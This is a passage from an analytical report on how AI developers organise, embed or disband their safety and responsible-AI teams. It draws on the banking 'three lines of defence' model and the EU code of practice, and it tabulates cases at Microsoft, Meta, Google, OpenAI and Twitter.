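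A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans, so the officer may not be the only reason it avoided them. Bank losses are also much easier to measure than the harm an AI product does. But the study is still useful for deciding what to look at, because its score depends on the rank and pay of the person in charge of risk and leaves out how many people work for that person. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to compare the rank and pay of its head of safety with those of its heads of product and research. Outsiders can learn something about rank from reporting lines, but companies rarely publish the pay.

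### Mixed designs

Many banks and other companies combine embedded and central staff in a model called the "three lines of defence". The people who run the business are responsible for the risks it creates. A separate risk function sets rules, gives advice and challenges them. Auditors check both groups and report to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies this model to AI. Embedded safety staff belong with the people who run the business, and a central safety team belongs in the risk function. A company that moves its whole central team into product groups therefore strengthens the business side but leaves the risk function without safety staff.

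Of these cases, Microsoft's arrangement after 2023 is the closest to the model. It has champions and division leads inside the business, and the Office of Responsible AI and the AI Red Team outside the product groups. In November 2026, OpenAI let in outside assessors who do some of what auditors would do, although OpenAI decides what they can see.

A British parliamentary commission on banking wrote in 2013 that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who made the money. Ethics staff make the same complaint about product managers, and a better organisation chart does not give them that status.

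The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, tries to deal with status directly. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused. The chapter on safety and security distinguishes four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company handles severe risks, which is a job for the board or a similar independent body;
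- managing those risks from day to day;
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them;
- assuring the board that the whole process is adequate, for example through internal audit.

At least one senior executive must hold the monitoring role, and that executive may not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. The code also requires companies to give people in these roles appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. It sets no minimums, so a company could comply with a small team if it could show the team was adequate.

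OpenAI's merger of July 2026 may conflict with this rule, because one vice president, Mia Glaese, is now responsible for both research and safety. The code asks for one independent executive, not a separate reporting line for all safety staff, so the merger could still comply if OpenAI has given the monitoring role to somebody else. If it hasn't, the merger is hard to reconcile with the code, which OpenAI signed.

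### Telling embedding from abolition

Four checks can help an outsider, or a worried employee, decide whether a company has embedded a team's work or ended it.

Each of the old team's tasks should now have a named person responsible for it. The Next Web made this point about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which regulators, reporters and OpenAI's staff could hold to account for its judgements. The accessibility study shows that colleagues also need to know who is responsible.

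**Written duties.** The new job descriptions should include the safety work and the share of time it takes, or launches will crowd it out.

Safety staff moved into product and research teams should be able to stop a launch, or take a concern past their manager, at least as easily as the old team could. A company can meet this standard too easily if the old team had no such right.

Headcounts from before and after the move should use the same definition and be in full-time equivalents. The later count should come about a year after the move, so that it reflects attrition.

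The table applies the checks to the public record. "Not published" means only that outsiders can't tell.

| Case | Named posts | Written duties | Right to block or escalate | Counts before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, META, 2022 | None known | None known | None known | Whole team dismissed |
| Microsoft, ethics and society, 2022–23 | Partly: champions, later division leads | Yes, in the Responsible AI Standard | Old team only advised; sensitive-use reviews continue | Team: about 30 (2020), then 7, then 0. All responsible-AI staff: nearly 350, then over 400 |
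| Meta, Responsible Innovation, 2022 | Not published | Not published | Old team only advised | About two dozen before; "most" still at Meta six months later |
| Meta, Responsible AI, 2023 | Destination groups only | Not published | Old team had little power | About 25 before; nothing after |
| Google, Responsible Innovation, 2024 | Destination unit only | Unclear even to some staff | Not published | About 30 before; about 27 moved, 3 stayed |
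| OpenAI, Superalignment, 2024 | One leader, who left within months | Not published | None known | About 25 reassigned; nothing after |
| Meta, product-risk reviewers, 2025 | Product teams answer for their own changes | Yes, a questionnaire and set requirements | Lost for most changes | Reportedly over 100 jobs cut; total not published |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment, 2026 | None: spokesperson could not say which teams members joined | "Similar" work, no details | None known | 7 reassigned; nothing after |
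| OpenAI, Preparedness, 2026 | Three subject leaders, not named, under the head of safety | Partly, in the Preparedness Framework | Advisory group still recommends; leadership decides | Not published |
| Google, AI responsibility, 2026 | Team moved whole | Company says unchanged | Not published | About 90; company says unchanged |

Microsoft comes closest to passing, though it isn't clear who now gives designers the advice that its closed team provided. OpenAI's record is more complete for Preparedness than for Mission Alignment.

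The clearest loss of power is among Meta's product-risk reviewers, although Meta did not announce that it was disbanding a team. Google's 2026 move does well on the counts, if the company keeps its word. But the checks don't cover changes to a team's reporting line, which can happen while its posts, duties and headcount stay the same. Anyone who uses the checks should therefore also ask who reviews the performance of the team's head.
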